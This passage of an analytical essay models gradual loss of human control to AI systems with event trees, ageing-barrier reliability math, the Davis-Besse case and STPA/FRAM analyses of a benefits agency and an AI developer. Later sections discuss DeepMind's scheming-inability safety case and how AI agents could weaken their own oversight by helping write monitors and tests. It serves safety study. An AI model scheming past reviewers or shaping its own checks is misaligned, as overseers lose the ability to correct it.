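Sienicki and Sienicki also show where a gradual loss belongs in the total probability. Let *E* be an existential outcome, which includes permanent disempowerment, let *C* be a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation, and let *Q* be the chance of avoiding *E* if *C* happens. Then:

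P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

A gradual loss without a catastrophe falls under the last term. To use invented figures, suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 0.02 and that humanity would avoid an existential outcome in nine out of ten catastrophes. The catastrophe branch then contributes 0.002. If the chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe is 0.01, the total is 0.012, and an analyst whose trees all begin with a catastrophe would report only a sixth of it. Sienicki and Sienicki give no figures. Their work is a conceptual study of pathways and barriers, not a formal engineering analysis with scores.

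### Ten delegations

Suppose an analyst estimates that elected governments would lose control of public spending after ten delegations, and that officials have a 0.8 chance of making and keeping each one. If the ten are independent, the chance that officials make and keep them all is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, which looks fairly reassuring.

The decisions are probably not independent, though. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that an institution loses some of its capacity for judgement each time it bypasses human judgement, which makes further delegation seem more reasonable and leaves people less able to contest it. An analyst could represent this by reducing the chance of refusal with each delegation. If it starts at 0.2 and falls by 30 per cent each time, it is 0.14 for the second delegation, 0.098 for the third and less than 0.01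 for the tenth. The chance that all ten happen rises to 0.50.

Refused proposals also tend to come back, perhaps with a new minister or a tighter budget. Suppose the chance of refusal stays at 0.2, but each refused proposal returns up to twice more, with an independent decision each time. Officials then have to refuse a delegation three times to stop it, and the chance of three refusals is 0.2³, or 0.008. The chance that all ten delegations go through is 0.992¹⁰, or about 0.92.

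Dependence between decisions can have a large effect even if refusals don't become rarer over time. An analyst may be unsure whether a government is permissive or strict. If a permissive government accepts each delegation with probability 0.98, a strict one does so with probability 0.62, and the two types are equally likely, the average for a single delegation is still 0.8. But a permissive government will probably accept all ten, so the overall probability of ten acceptances rises to 0.41.

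| Assumption about the ten delegations | Chance that all ten happen |
|---|---|
| Independent, 0.8 each | 0.11 |
| Government either permissive or strict, 0.8 on average | 0.41 |
| Chance of refusal starts at 0.2 and shrinks by 30 per cent a step | 0.50 |
| Independent, with two more attempts after a refusal | 0.92 |

A modest error in the single-step estimate matters less. If the true figure were 0.75 or 0.85 instead of 0.8, the answer in the simplest case would be 0.06 or 0.20. The single-step estimate would have to be 0.992 to produce 0.92 without repeated attempts. An analyst would therefore learn more from studying how refusals affect each other and how often proposals return than from refining the 0.8 estimate.

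Repetition can also favour human control. Suppose that each of the ten delegations, once made, is reviewed every year for ten years, and that each review has a 3 per cent chance of permanently reversing it. The chance that all ten survive is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.05. Even with repeated proposals, these reviews reduce the chance of ending the decade with all ten in place from 0.92 to about 0.04. The optimistic and pessimistic versions of this example differ mainly in whether supporters or opponents of delegation get repeated chances.

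The likelihood bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use would be too wide to show some of these differences. The band for odds between 1:1 and 1:10 includes probabilities of both 0.11 and 0.50, so two analysts who disagreed about whether refusals become rarer could report the same band. This may not matter for a decision about a global catastrophe, because either probability would be alarming, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether protecting the power to refuse would make much difference.

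### Whether long sequences understate risk

An analyst can make almost any outcome look unlikely by listing enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. Some writers on AI risk call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and it is an obvious danger in a model built from delegations.

The number of steps depends partly on how the analyst describes the process. Ten steps with a probability of 0.9 each give a combined probability of 0.35. If the analyst splits every step in two, for example into approving a system and installing it, but hesitates to give any step more than 0.9, the combined probability falls to 0.12, although the process hasn't changed. Each half-step would need a probability of about 0.95 to keep the result the same.

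When estimating the probability of each step, people also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. The estimate for the tenth delegation should assume a government that has already accepted nine, to which the tenth may look like routine modernisation. An analyst who pictures today's government at every step will overstate the resistance to later delegations.

Long sequences can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Perhaps governments would lose control of spending after any seven of the ten delegations. If the decisions are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, as originally assumed, the probability of at least seven delegations is 0.88, compared with 0.11 for all ten.

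Defenders of the method can reply that all these mistakes lie in the estimates. The probability of a sequence is the product of its conditional probabilities, so an analyst who gets those right will get the right answer. Estimating the whole scenario at once invites the opposite mistake, because a detailed story often seems more believable than a vague one even though added detail can't make it more probable. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the transitions for a similar reason, to stop an argument from moving unnoticed from the claim that a serious harm is plausible to the much stronger claim that humanity could never recover.

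Wisakanto and colleagues guard against understating risk by keeping the highest well-justified estimate when assessors still disagree after discussion. In a long sequence, this can inflate the overall estimate, because upward adjustments compound too. Raising the probability of each of the ten steps from 0.8 to 0.9 more than triples the combined probability, from 0.11 to 0.35.

The defenders are right about the mathematics, but nobody has a record from which to estimate the probability of a refusal at the tenth decision after nine acceptances. An analyst can at least estimate the probability of the whole scenario directly and compare it with the product of the probabilities for each step. A large gap would suggest that the sequence has missed a dependence between steps or another route to the outcome, or that the overall estimate relies too much on how convincing the story sounds.

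### Whether a conventional threshold is an event

Parts of the process may involve no decision. For example, nobody decides that wages should fall below half of national income. An analyst can still set a threshold by convention and treat crossing it as an event. This fits Chin's definition of an event as the "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances", and Wisakanto and colleagues accept critical thresholds as links in a pathway.

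It is harder to tell whether crossing a threshold changes anything. When the last caseworker who can decide claims unaided retires, the agency loses its fallback, whether or not anyone records the date. But a fall from 51 to 49 per cent in the share of appeals that people decide may have no effect. If that share starts at 100 per cent and falls by 8 points a year, it reaches 50 per cent after six years and three months and 40 per cent fifteen months later, so the date of the event depends on which threshold the analyst chose. Both forecasts come from the trend, and calling the crossing an event adds no information about how likely it is.

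People can give a conventional threshold real effects by attaching a response to it, as governments do with famine declarations and flood warnings. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest using risk levels to trigger closer monitoring, compulsory safeguards or a halt to deployment. If the agency had to rehire caseworkers whenever people decided fewer than half of appeals, the 50 per cent mark would become part of a barrier. An event tree could then include the chance that the agency measured the share honestly and the chance that it acted on the result.

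Someone would still have to choose the threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki propose no universal threshold for human influence, and note that any usable scale would have to specify whose influence counts and which decisions people can still contest. The choice also depends on how long recovery takes. If the share is falling by 8 points a year and the agency needs two years to recruit and train caseworkers, a rule meant to keep the share above 50 per cent has to take effect when it reaches 66.

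## The case for treating oversight as an ageing safety barrier

Analysts can also model a gradual loss of oversight in an event tree without adding any new events. They keep an ordinary initiating event, such as a faulty software update at the benefits agency, and let the barriers, including human oversight, become less reliable with age, as a relief valve does. Nuclear engineers worked out the mathematics for ageing valves decades ago, and corrosion at a reactor in Ohio later gave them a real case of slow damage to analyse.

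### How a standby part wears out

Many safety devices sit idle most of the time. A relief valve that has rusted shut looks like a working one until somebody tests it or the pressure rises. The event tree therefore has to include the share of time the valve is broken without anyone knowing, which engineers call its unavailability.

Suppose the valve breaks at a constant rate λ, and a crew tests it every *T* years and repairs it at once if it has failed. It could break at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays broken for half the interval before the crew finds out. As long as λ*T* is small, the average unavailability is about:

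q ≈ λT / 2

If the valve breaks 0.02 times a year and the crew tests it annually, the unavailability is 0.01, the same as in the boiler example. Under a similar rule in the NRC's handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2017), analysts count half of a period *t* plus the repair time.

Ageing adds one term. In the simplest model the failure rate rises in a straight line:

λ(t) = λ₀ + a·t

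Here λ₀ is the rate for a new valve, *t* is the valve's age and *a* is the increase per year. If the rate starts at 0.02 and rises by 0.004 a year, it reaches 0.06 after ten years and 0.10 after twenty. With annual tests, the unavailability rises from 0.01 to 0.03 and then to 0.05. The expected frequency of a boiler burst therefore rises from once in 20,000 years with a new valve to once in 4,000 years with a twenty-year-old valve.

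If the crew tests the twenty-year-old valve four times a year, its unavailability falls to about 0.013 because the crew finds each failure sooner, but the valve keeps ageing. Replacing the valve renews it, which brings the failure rate back to 0.02. If the crew installs a new valve every five years and tests once a year, the average unavailability stays at about 0.015. A repair may not count as renewal, since freeing a stuck valve doesn't reverse its ageing.

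### What the NRC's ageing studies found

In 1987 the reactor licensing office of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the agency's researchers how much ageing added to the risk to the public, partly because it expected owners to apply to run their reactors beyond their original licences. William Vesely of Science Applications International Corporation, a contractor, led the work behind the NRC's *Evaluations of core melt frequency effects due to component aging and maintenance* (1990). In his method, the analyst uses a plant's existing probabilistic risk assessment to work out how much the frequency of core damage rises for each unit of availability a component loses, then multiplies this by the availability lost to ageing.

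In a boiling-water reactor example described by Beckjord (1992) in *Transmittal of Research Information Letter*, ageing raised the unavailability of certain valves in the cooling-water system from 0.001 to about 0.29 if the crew kept to its usual test schedule. Ageing in either of two such valves alone added about 0.00001 a year to the frequency of core damage. Ageing in both together added a further 0.0001, ten times as much, because a plant can cope with losing one valve far more easily than with losing both. An analyst who modelled ageing in one component at a time would have missed most of the added risk.

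Vesely's team also found that the results were "very sensitive" to the maintenance programme. In one alternative programme, the crew tested 14 motor-operated valves every six months instead of every eighteen and replaced them every five years. Under the standard programme for a pressurised-water reactor, the added risk rose to large spikes, then fell after each round of replacements. Beckjord, who headed the NRC's research office, took the spikes as a sign that replacements were too infrequent.

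Analysts still mostly leave ageing out of routine PRA, mainly because they lack data. Estimating a constant failure rate requires only a count of failures, but estimating an ageing rate requires failures sorted by the age of the part. Vesely's team could use ageing rates that experts had estimated in 1988 to rank research priorities. Beckjord warned that these rates were very uncertain and that plant records were scarce. He thought the method was more useful for ranking components than for estimating total risk, and the NRC had not decided what role it should play in regulation.

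There is also a reasonable argument for leaving ageing out. According to another report for the NRC, moving parts such as pumps and valves generally don't pose a significant ageing problem, with some exceptions, because good maintenance includes replacing them in time. A constant failure rate is then a fair approximation, but only if people keep doing the maintenance. An analyst who uses a constant rate for human reviewers makes the same assumption about their upkeep.

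Later researchers showed that a full plant model can include ageing. A team working for the NRC added a model of pipe walls thinning through corrosion to the Surry plant's PRA and obtained a core damage frequency that changed over time. Analysts working for the CNSC, the Canadian nuclear regulator, used the straight-line formula and found that an exponential one gave only slightly higher results. The choice of formula may therefore matter less than the ageing rate, which still has to be measured.

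### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor head

On 16 February 2002 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shut down to refuel and to inspect the nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor vessel. Inspectors found leaking cracks in three nozzles. One nozzle came loose during repair, and on 7 March the owner, FirstEnergy, discovered a hole the size of a pineapple in the vessel head, a steel cap six inches thick. The audit office of the US Congress called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island (GAO, 2004).

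The cooling water in such a reactor contains boric acid. This water had leaked through a crack in the nozzle and eaten away the carbon steel around it, probably for six to eight years. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches.

The plant's staff had seen signs of the leak. In 1999 they had to clean deposits off the air coolers in the reactor building nine times, after several years of not having to clean them. The deposits were reddish brown, and FirstEnergy thought the coolers themselves were corroding, according to Nuclear Engineering International. During the refuelling outage of 2000, an NRC inspector based at the plant was shown rust and boric acid on the vessel head. FirstEnergy later said that staff had recognised each problem but had seen "no collective significance" in them, and it was unsure whether staff could have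 used the signs to find the hole in time. John Grobe, a regional safety director at the NRC, said that finding it earlier would have prevented damage on that scale.

After the discovery, NRC staff did a precursor analysis. A precursor is an event or condition that could have led to an accident but did not. Analysts enter what was wrong into the plant's PRA and calculate how likely core damage had been. *Risk Assessment in Event Evaluation* (Smith, Kelly and colleagues, 2016) traces the technique to a recommendation by an NRC review group around 1977. The agency has since analysed more than 600 precursors, the earliest from 1969.

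The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) covers the year before the discovery and includes two other defects that FirstEnergy reported later in 2002. Loose paint and debris could have clogged the sump from which the emergency pumps draw water after a leak, and fibres in that water could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. To estimate how close the vessel head had come to bursting, the analysts asked experts how large the hole might have been a year earlier, then simulated its growth many times and compared each result with the strength of the remaining metal. The estimated frequency of a large loss of coolant rose 6,000-fold, from 0.000005 to 0.03 a year.

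The rest of the calculation used an ordinary event tree. The analysts estimated a 0.2 chance that the sump would clog after a large leak and a 0.8 chance that the operators would fail to recover from the clogging. This sequence contributed 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.005. Together with the other sequences, the defects added 0.006 to the year's probability of core damage, which would normally have been 0.000063. The NRC calls a precursor significant if this increase is 0.001 or more.

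| Defects in the calculation | Added probability of core damage in one year |
|---|---|
| Debris around the sump | 0.000001 |
| High-pressure pumps | 0.000003 |
| Damaged vessel head | 0.0006 |
| All three together | 0.006 |

The three separate figures add up to only about a tenth of the combined one. As with Vesely's two valves, a weakness that hardly mattered alone became dangerous when combined with another. But part of the gap arose because the analysts also dropped an older, much more optimistic estimate of the sump's reliability in the combined case. The *Reactor Safety Study* had put the chance of debris plugging a sump at one in a million, with almost no explanation.

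The final figure is also uncertain, since changing only the assumptions about the vessel head moves it between about 0.003 and 0.03. But critics can examine the parts of the estimate, such as the growth rate of the hole, as they can with the *Reactor Safety Study*.

The case is good evidence that an event tree can represent slow damage once somebody has found it, but poor evidence that the tree would have given a warning. Until March 2002 an analyst would have used the frequency for a sound vessel head. The known danger that winter was a cracked nozzle shooting out of the head, and the precursor analysts later estimated that six weeks of this danger alone added only 0.000006. The US Energy Department's *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* treats the corrosion as largely the first of its kind, with warning signs much less obviously connected to the outcome than those before the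 two space shuttle accidents. People who oversee AI systems may be in a similar position, with many small signs and no earlier case to compare them with.

### Reviewers, escalation routes and fallback staff

An analyst could treat three kinds of oversight at the benefits agency as ageing barriers: caseworkers who review the AI system's drafts, an escalation route to someone with the authority to stop the system, and fallback staff who can decide claims by hand while it is off. Each barrier can fail without anyone noticing, and the agency can test and renew it.

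| Barrier | Hidden failure | Test | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | They approve drafts without checking them properly | Slip drafts with known errors into the queue | More time per case, training, practice on whole claims |
| Escalation route | The person in charge has left, or nobody answers | Raise a false alarm and time the response | Appoint and train a successor |
| Fallback staff | They no longer know the rules well enough | Decide a day's claims without the system | Recruit and retrain |

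The escalation route fits the valve formula well because it either works or doesn't. Suppose it breaks about once in five years, usually because somebody changes jobs. If the agency holds one drill a year, the route is broken about 10 per cent of the time. With monthly drills, that falls to less than 1 per cent. Without drills, the route would have a 63 per cent chance of being broken after five years.

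Reviewers gradually miss more errors rather than failing at a particular moment, so the analyst should measure the share of planted errors they miss and use it directly as the barrier's failure probability. The test needs enough planted errors to give a reasonably precise estimate. If reviewers truly miss 10 per cent, a test with a hundred planted errors will usually give a result between 4 and 16 per cent. Such a test would detect a rise to 30 per cent but could easily miss a rise to 13. How fast reviewers lose their skills is an empirical question.

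A test also has to resemble the emergency. The loose paint at Davis-Besse had been there since the plant was built, and the sump had never had to work with debris in the water. Staff who can decide a few simple claims may not cope when the system has been down for a week and thousands of families are waiting.

Agencies could also study precursors, such as an error that got past two reviews before the third stopped it. The error did no harm, but it shows how close the agency came to missing it. *Applications of Reliability Degradation Analysis* (Vesely and Samanta, 1996) uses records of wear and maintenance to estimate how often a pump will be unavailable. The equivalent records for oversight might include late responses to alarms, corrections by supervisors, and the dates of refresher courses. These records would accumulate much faster than records of disasters.

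### Three reviews of the same decision

Suppose three people review each decision and each misses 10 per cent of the errors. If their misses are independent, an error gets past all three with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. If each reviewer's miss rate gradually triples to 30 per cent, that probability rises 27-fold, to 0.3³, or 0.027.

Their misses are unlikely to be independent. All three may have had the same training, rely on the same summary of the file, or trust the system for the same reason. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a simple way to include it is to assume that a fixed share β of each reviewer's misses comes from a cause that affects everyone. If each reviewer misses a share *q* of the errors, the probability that all three miss an error is roughly:

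P ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)³

If three reviewers share a tenth of their misses and each misses 10 per cent of problems, the probability that all three miss the same problem is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.011. If each misses 30 per cent, the probability is 0.03 + 0.27³, or about 0.050.

| Each reviewer misses | Independent misses | A tenth of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 30 per cent | 0.027 | 0.050 |

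The shared cause makes an undetected error about eleven times as likely even before anyone's skills fade. Adding a fourth reviewer at that stage would only reduce the probability from 0.0107 to 0.0101. Giving one reviewer the original documents instead of the AI system's summary might reduce it much more.

The share of misses with a common cause, β, can also grow. If the reviewers all start using the same AI assistant to check the drafts, perhaps half of their misses will have a common cause. If each reviewer misses 30 per cent of errors, the probability that an error gets past all of them then rises from 0.050 to about 0.15. An analyst who models the miss rate as changing over time but keeps β fixed would overlook this increase. The agency could detect it with planted errors only if it recorded which reviewers missed the same ones.

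### Where people differ from pumps

Steel corrodes at the same speed whatever a plant's competitors do, but competition can speed up the decay of AI oversight. An analyst therefore can't safely project the ageing rate *a* from past records. Reactor owners have commercial interests too, and these can delay inspections. The campaign group NIRS (2002) describes the date of the Davis-Besse shutdown as a compromise, in which FirstEnergy moved it from 30 March to 16 February.

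People can also remove a barrier that is in perfect condition. Siu notes in *Dynamic PRA for Nuclear Power Plants* that operators at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima turned down, disabled or shut off equipment meant to protect the reactor, for reasons that came from their training and the situation. He regards such actions as one of the great unsolved problems in human reliability analysis. A manager who waives reviews to clear a backlog does something similar, and a gradually rising failure rate does not describe it well.

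Renewal is less dependable for people than for equipment. A factory can supply a new pump to replace a worn one, but new caseworkers need experienced ones to train them and ordinary claims to practise on. Suppose the reviewers' miss rate rises by 4 percentage points a year from 10 per cent, and the agency retrains them every five years. If retraining restores them fully, the rate moves between 10 and 30 per cent. If each retraining reverses only half of the accumulated increase, the rate eventually moves between 30 and 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, if all three reviewers share a tenth of their misses, about one error in seven gets past all of them. If the last people who could teach the work have retired, retraining may restore almost none of the lost skill.

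The barrier also has more errors to catch as organisations delegate more decisions. Suppose an AI system decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. Three fresh reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of the errors, with a tenth of their misses shared, let about 21 through. When each misses 30 per cent, they let through about 100. If the number of claims has also risen tenfold, they let through about 1,000. An AI system with a tenth of the error rate would bring that back to about 100. But if the agency doesn't hire more reviewers, each has a tenth of the time per claim, and the miss rate will probably rise for that reason alone.

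### An assumption of stable oversight

AI companies already rely on barriers of this kind when they argue that their systems are safe. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for using Gemini 2.5 Pro internally. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. One premise was that employees would oversee AI systems at least as well as they oversee each other, so a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to get past them.

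In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) objected that DeepMind had assumed this oversight without giving evidence for it. They wanted data on how reviewers and monitors perform in practice, and proof that the layers of oversight don't fail together. They also objected that oversight is "not stable over time", because commercial pressure favours weaker checks, people grow more trusting, and the capacity for review probably won't keep up with the volume of AI output. DeepMind had already acknowledged some of these weaknesses, including the commercial pressure.

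A serious objection to an ageing model is that AI systems help to write the monitors, tests and logs that people later use to oversee AI. The supervised systems can therefore change their own supervision, whereas a valve doesn't become less reliable because of the steam it is supposed to release. An analyst can raise β to allow for this, but has no obvious way to decide by how much.

Barrett and colleagues did not show that the model was dangerous, and they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. They recommend that a safety case include something like a maintenance schedule, stating how long the case remains valid, which changes require a new assessment, and how the company will collect evidence of problems in the meantime. DeepMind had limited its case to the model's immediate successors within four months, but had not tied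 that limit to anything measurable.

They also describe how people could lose control without a hostile AI and, at first, without any error. As a system proves reliable, teams hand over more work, check less of it, and eventually no longer understand the work well enough to intervene. A count of undetected errors would miss most of this process, so the analyst would do better to report the unavailability of oversight separately. For the benefits agency, that is the probability that its staff could not decide claims by hand when the agency wanted them to.

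## The case for analysing control structures instead of failure chains

Even if a barrier is ageing, an event tree shows no harm until the barrier fails. One school of safety engineering starts instead from accidents in which every part worked. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when rental cars would not start after a ferry crossing in Washington State. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, and the ferry had moved it. The ferry service stopped until tow trucks had removed the cars. The device, the cars and the ferries all worked as their designers intended, so an analyst looking for a broken part would have found none.

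Engineers of this school treat safety as a problem of control, in which people and machines have to keep a system within limits while the system and the pressures on it change. This fits what happened at the benefits agency better than a failure chain does, since each delegation there also worked as intended.

### Drift towards the safety boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen (not Norman Rasmussen, who led the *Reactor Safety Study*) explained how a system can become dangerous without anyone deciding to take a risk. He pictured everyday work as moving within three boundaries. The firm goes out of business if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and the work is no longer safe if it crosses the third. Managers press for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and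 both pressures push working practice towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns counter these pressures only while the campaigns are running.

Having several layers of protection can hide this movement. If a crew disables one layer, the others still prevent an accident, so the crew has no reason to restore it. How close the crew is to an accident also depends on what other people have done to the other layers.

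Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. He traces the accident to decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, harbour berths, timetables and crew working patterns. Different people made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money or time, and none could see the whole situation. He thinks that if someone had prevented the final error, another error would very likely have caused an accident later.

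He also cites court reports on Bhopal and Chernobyl. Such cases are good evidence that drift can precede a disaster, but they can't show how often firms drift and then correct themselves, because those firms rarely end up in court.

Rasmussen still thought PRA suited nuclear plants, where engineers understand the hazard and staff can check each defence's failure rate during operation. For other systems, he thought the most promising remedy was to show people where the safety boundary lay and let them practise working near it. Simply adding a safety margin may not help for long, because people adapt and use it up. For example, managers who hire an extra reviewer might then feel safe delegating more. Rasmussen's remedy is hard to apply to gradual disempowerment, which has no agreed safety boundary.

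### Managers, reviewers and an AI caseworker

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the idea of safety as control into a general model of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Its basic unit is a loop in which a controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller uses this feedback to maintain a process model, its picture of the state of the process. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates the danger of a wrong process model with the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's legs shook as they unfolded and set off the touchdown sensors. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, which destroyed the spacecraft.

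System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for finding such problems in advance. An analyst could apply its four steps to the managers, human reviewers and AI caseworker at the benefits agency.

The analyst starts with the losses that the people concerned find unacceptable, such as families going without rent money they are entitled to. A hazard is a system state that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. Here, the hazard is that the AI caseworker decides claims without anyone at the agency knowing how many it gets wrong. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the agency must know the error rate for every group of claims the AI caseworker decides.

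Next, the analyst draws the control structure. Managers choose which groups of claims need human review, and reviewers correct the AI caseworker's drafts. As feedback, the reviewers receive the drafts and the managers receive a monthly correction rate. The analyst then considers four ways each control action could be unsafe.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example at the agency |
|---|---|
| Not taking the action when the system needs it | Managers do not restore review when errors rise |
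| Taking the action when it creates a hazard | Managers exempt a group of claims that contains many errors |
| Acting too early, too late or out of order | Managers restore review after the reviewers have left |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | Managers end a period of double-checking before they have seen a full year's claims |

Finally, the analyst looks for causal scenarios, which explain why sensible people might take these actions. Suppose the agency handles 100,000 claims a year, and at first reviewers check every draft. The AI caseworker gets 2 per cent of drafts wrong and the reviewers catch nine errors in ten, so they correct 1.8 per cent of drafts. Managers think this rate is low, so they exempt the simplest claims from review, then other groups, until reviewers check only 10,000 drafts a year. The correction rate among the drafts they check is still 1.8 per cent.

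Meanwhile, more people in the exempt groups have irregular earnings. The AI caseworker follows its specification exactly, but the specification is wrong for these people, so the error rate among exempt claims rises to 5 per cent. Claimants can appeal, but the AI caseworker decides the first round using the same specification. The agency now makes 4,700 errors a year instead of 2,000, and its reviewers catch 180 of them instead of 1,800, but the managers' report has not changed.

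No component has failed. The AI caseworker meets its specification, the reviewers are as careful as ever, and the managers respond sensibly to the figure they receive. Planting errors in the review queue, as one would to test an ageing barrier, would not reveal a problem either, because the reviewers still catch nine in ten of the errors they see. As Rasmussen puts it, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," and the feedback channel here has decayed because it now covers only a tenth of the claims.

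The agency could fix this by having reviewers check a random sample of 2,000 exempt claims each year. They would correct about 90, or 4.5 per cent, and the managers would see that something had changed. An analyst who already knew about the gap could include it in an event tree as a barrier that misses most errors. STPA is useful here because it gives the analyst a systematic way to find the gap.

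*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) used STPA to analyse a Dutch municipality where something similar could happen. Caseworkers there decide who qualifies for welfare with the help of Avola, a program that applies coded legal rules and does not learn from data. A caseworker who disagrees with Avola may have to justify the decision to quality-assurance staff, so it is easier to agree. Complaints go back to the caseworker responsible, and perhaps nobody combines them to look for patterns. The municipality gave no error rate in its own assessment, on the grounds that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". These weaknesses could lead to wrongful refusals, but the analysis, which drew on eight participants from the municipality, ombudsman offices and civil society groups, did not establish that any had occurred.

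### Three methods applied to an AI company

AI companies also delegate work to their own systems. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic developer of advanced AI whose staff use AI agents to write code. One loss they wanted to prevent was the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. They rejected event trees and fault trees because a gradual loss of control may involve no failed part or clear trigger.

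They drew the system boundary around the company and reconstructed its controls from public sources. These included companies' safety frameworks and risk reports, and laws such as California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. They then applied STPA and two related methods, STECA and FRAM.

STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is a method for checking an early description of a system for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback. Carlucci and colleagues listed 21 control relationships and found four control actions that the public sources did not assign to anyone, including pausing a model when confidence in it falls and reporting incidents to the regulator. For four other controls, such as restrictions on access, they could not find who wrote and updated the policy. If nobody does, many small exceptions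 could add up with no one responsible for the total.

They also report that a named officer can expand a model's use before a full audit, but that no named person can reduce it. Their own table weakens this finding, because it lists the same officer as having authority over decisions that include restricting deployment. These are also gaps in the public record, and companies may have filled them internally.

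Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to examine a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the AI agent as controllers. In one unsafe control action, the order to stop the agent came too late. The oversight team might see the problem in time but have to wait for approval, or the warning might be stuck in a queue. In either case, the people and equipment could be working normally, and the company would still need a faster procedure.

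Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel described in a 2012 book, to find accidents that could arise from ordinary variation in work. They divide the work into activities and describe each by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and whatever regulates it. The output of one activity may be an input to another or may regulate it, so variations can spread and combine. A slightly vague request, plausible but incomplete code and a hurried review might each be acceptable alone but together let a serious error through.

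Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM and found that one set of company policies governs how developers use the agent, what the agent can do, how staff review its code and how they monitor it. Over months, managers might grant exceptions, remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, and leave review requirements unchanged as the volume of code grows. Each choice is reasonable, but together they weaken all four activities. The agent also helps to write the tests that people use to judge its work, so those tests may come to share its biases.

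These are plausible ways a company could lose control, not observed cases. FRAM analysts are meant to watch people at work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how the work should happen. They also used a language model to suggest some of the patterns. They recommend that developers check the patterns against internal records, such as the number and age of exceptions and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer.

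### Likelihoods and boundaries

None of these methods gives a likelihood. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 STPA scenarios and grouped them into roughly 30 types, but did not rank them because the public data could not support estimates. Such a list would give little help to a manager who can implement only three remedies. Rasmussen's diagram shows the direction of drift but not its speed, although *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a simulation with feedback loops.

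Leveson and Thomas reply that analysts can rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, and that probability estimates can be dangerous because they give people a reason to ignore a hazard. Leveson describes a chemical company that judged a catalyst to be inert in the 1970s. The catalyst's composition later changed, and it was involved in two explosions at the company's plants. Engineers designing a new plant still treated it as inert, and that plant later had a serious accident.

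The example is a stronger argument against using outdated estimates than against estimating at all. It also supports Leveson's proposal to list the assumptions on which safety depends and watch for signs that they no longer hold. The first explosion was such a sign, much like the precursors that the NRC studies. One assumption worth monitoring at the benefits agency would be that the claims that reviewers see are typical of all claims.

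Leveson and Thomas also say that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more. For some of these comparisons, they refer readers to MIT's own STAMP workshops. Finding more scenarios also does not necessarily prevent more accidents.

For gradual disempowerment, the boundary of the analysis may matter more than the missing likelihoods. Carlucci and colleagues exclude society from their analysis because they think a wider one would be too diffuse to produce practical requirements. But an analysis of one company can lead to recommendations for slower deployment or more reviewers without showing the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

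Defenders of these methods can reply that analysts are free to draw a larger control structure. Rasmussen's diagram runs from the hazardous process through staff, managers and regulators up to government. Leveson and Thomas count regulation, insurance and the courts as safety controls, and the map that de Troya and colleagues drew for Avola extends to the city council, the ministry and parliament. Rasmussen's map of the shipping industry even includes competition, which in the depressed market of the 1980s neutralised the insurers and national authorities that should have restrained shipowners.

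This is a good reply as far as regulators are concerned. An analyst could even treat citizens as controllers of the state, acting on it through votes and strikes. If elections no longer changed how a government spent money, citizens would still be voting, but the state would have stopped responding. STPA already includes scenarios in which a controller acts and the controlled process doesn't respond. These scenarios need no initiating event to represent the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and they prompt the analyst to ask why the state stopped responding.

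Markets are harder to analyse this way. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw a system's boundary around the parts its designers have some control over, but nobody designs the competition between AI companies. Someone must also decide whose losses and control to include in the diagram, which de Troya and colleagues regard as a political choice. An analyst can draw an arrow from competitors to a regulator, but the arrow doesn't show how strong the pressure is or whether the regulator could withstand it.

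## The case for feedback models: system dynamics and tipping points

System dynamics models quantities that accumulate, the flows that change them and the feedback between them. A system dynamicist would replace the arrow from competitors to a regulator with an equation for how quickly competition weakens the regulator. The model then produces a path over time without an initiating event or a failed part. How much an analyst can learn from the path depends on the equations and the evidence for the numbers in them.

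### How small cuts can have a lasting effect

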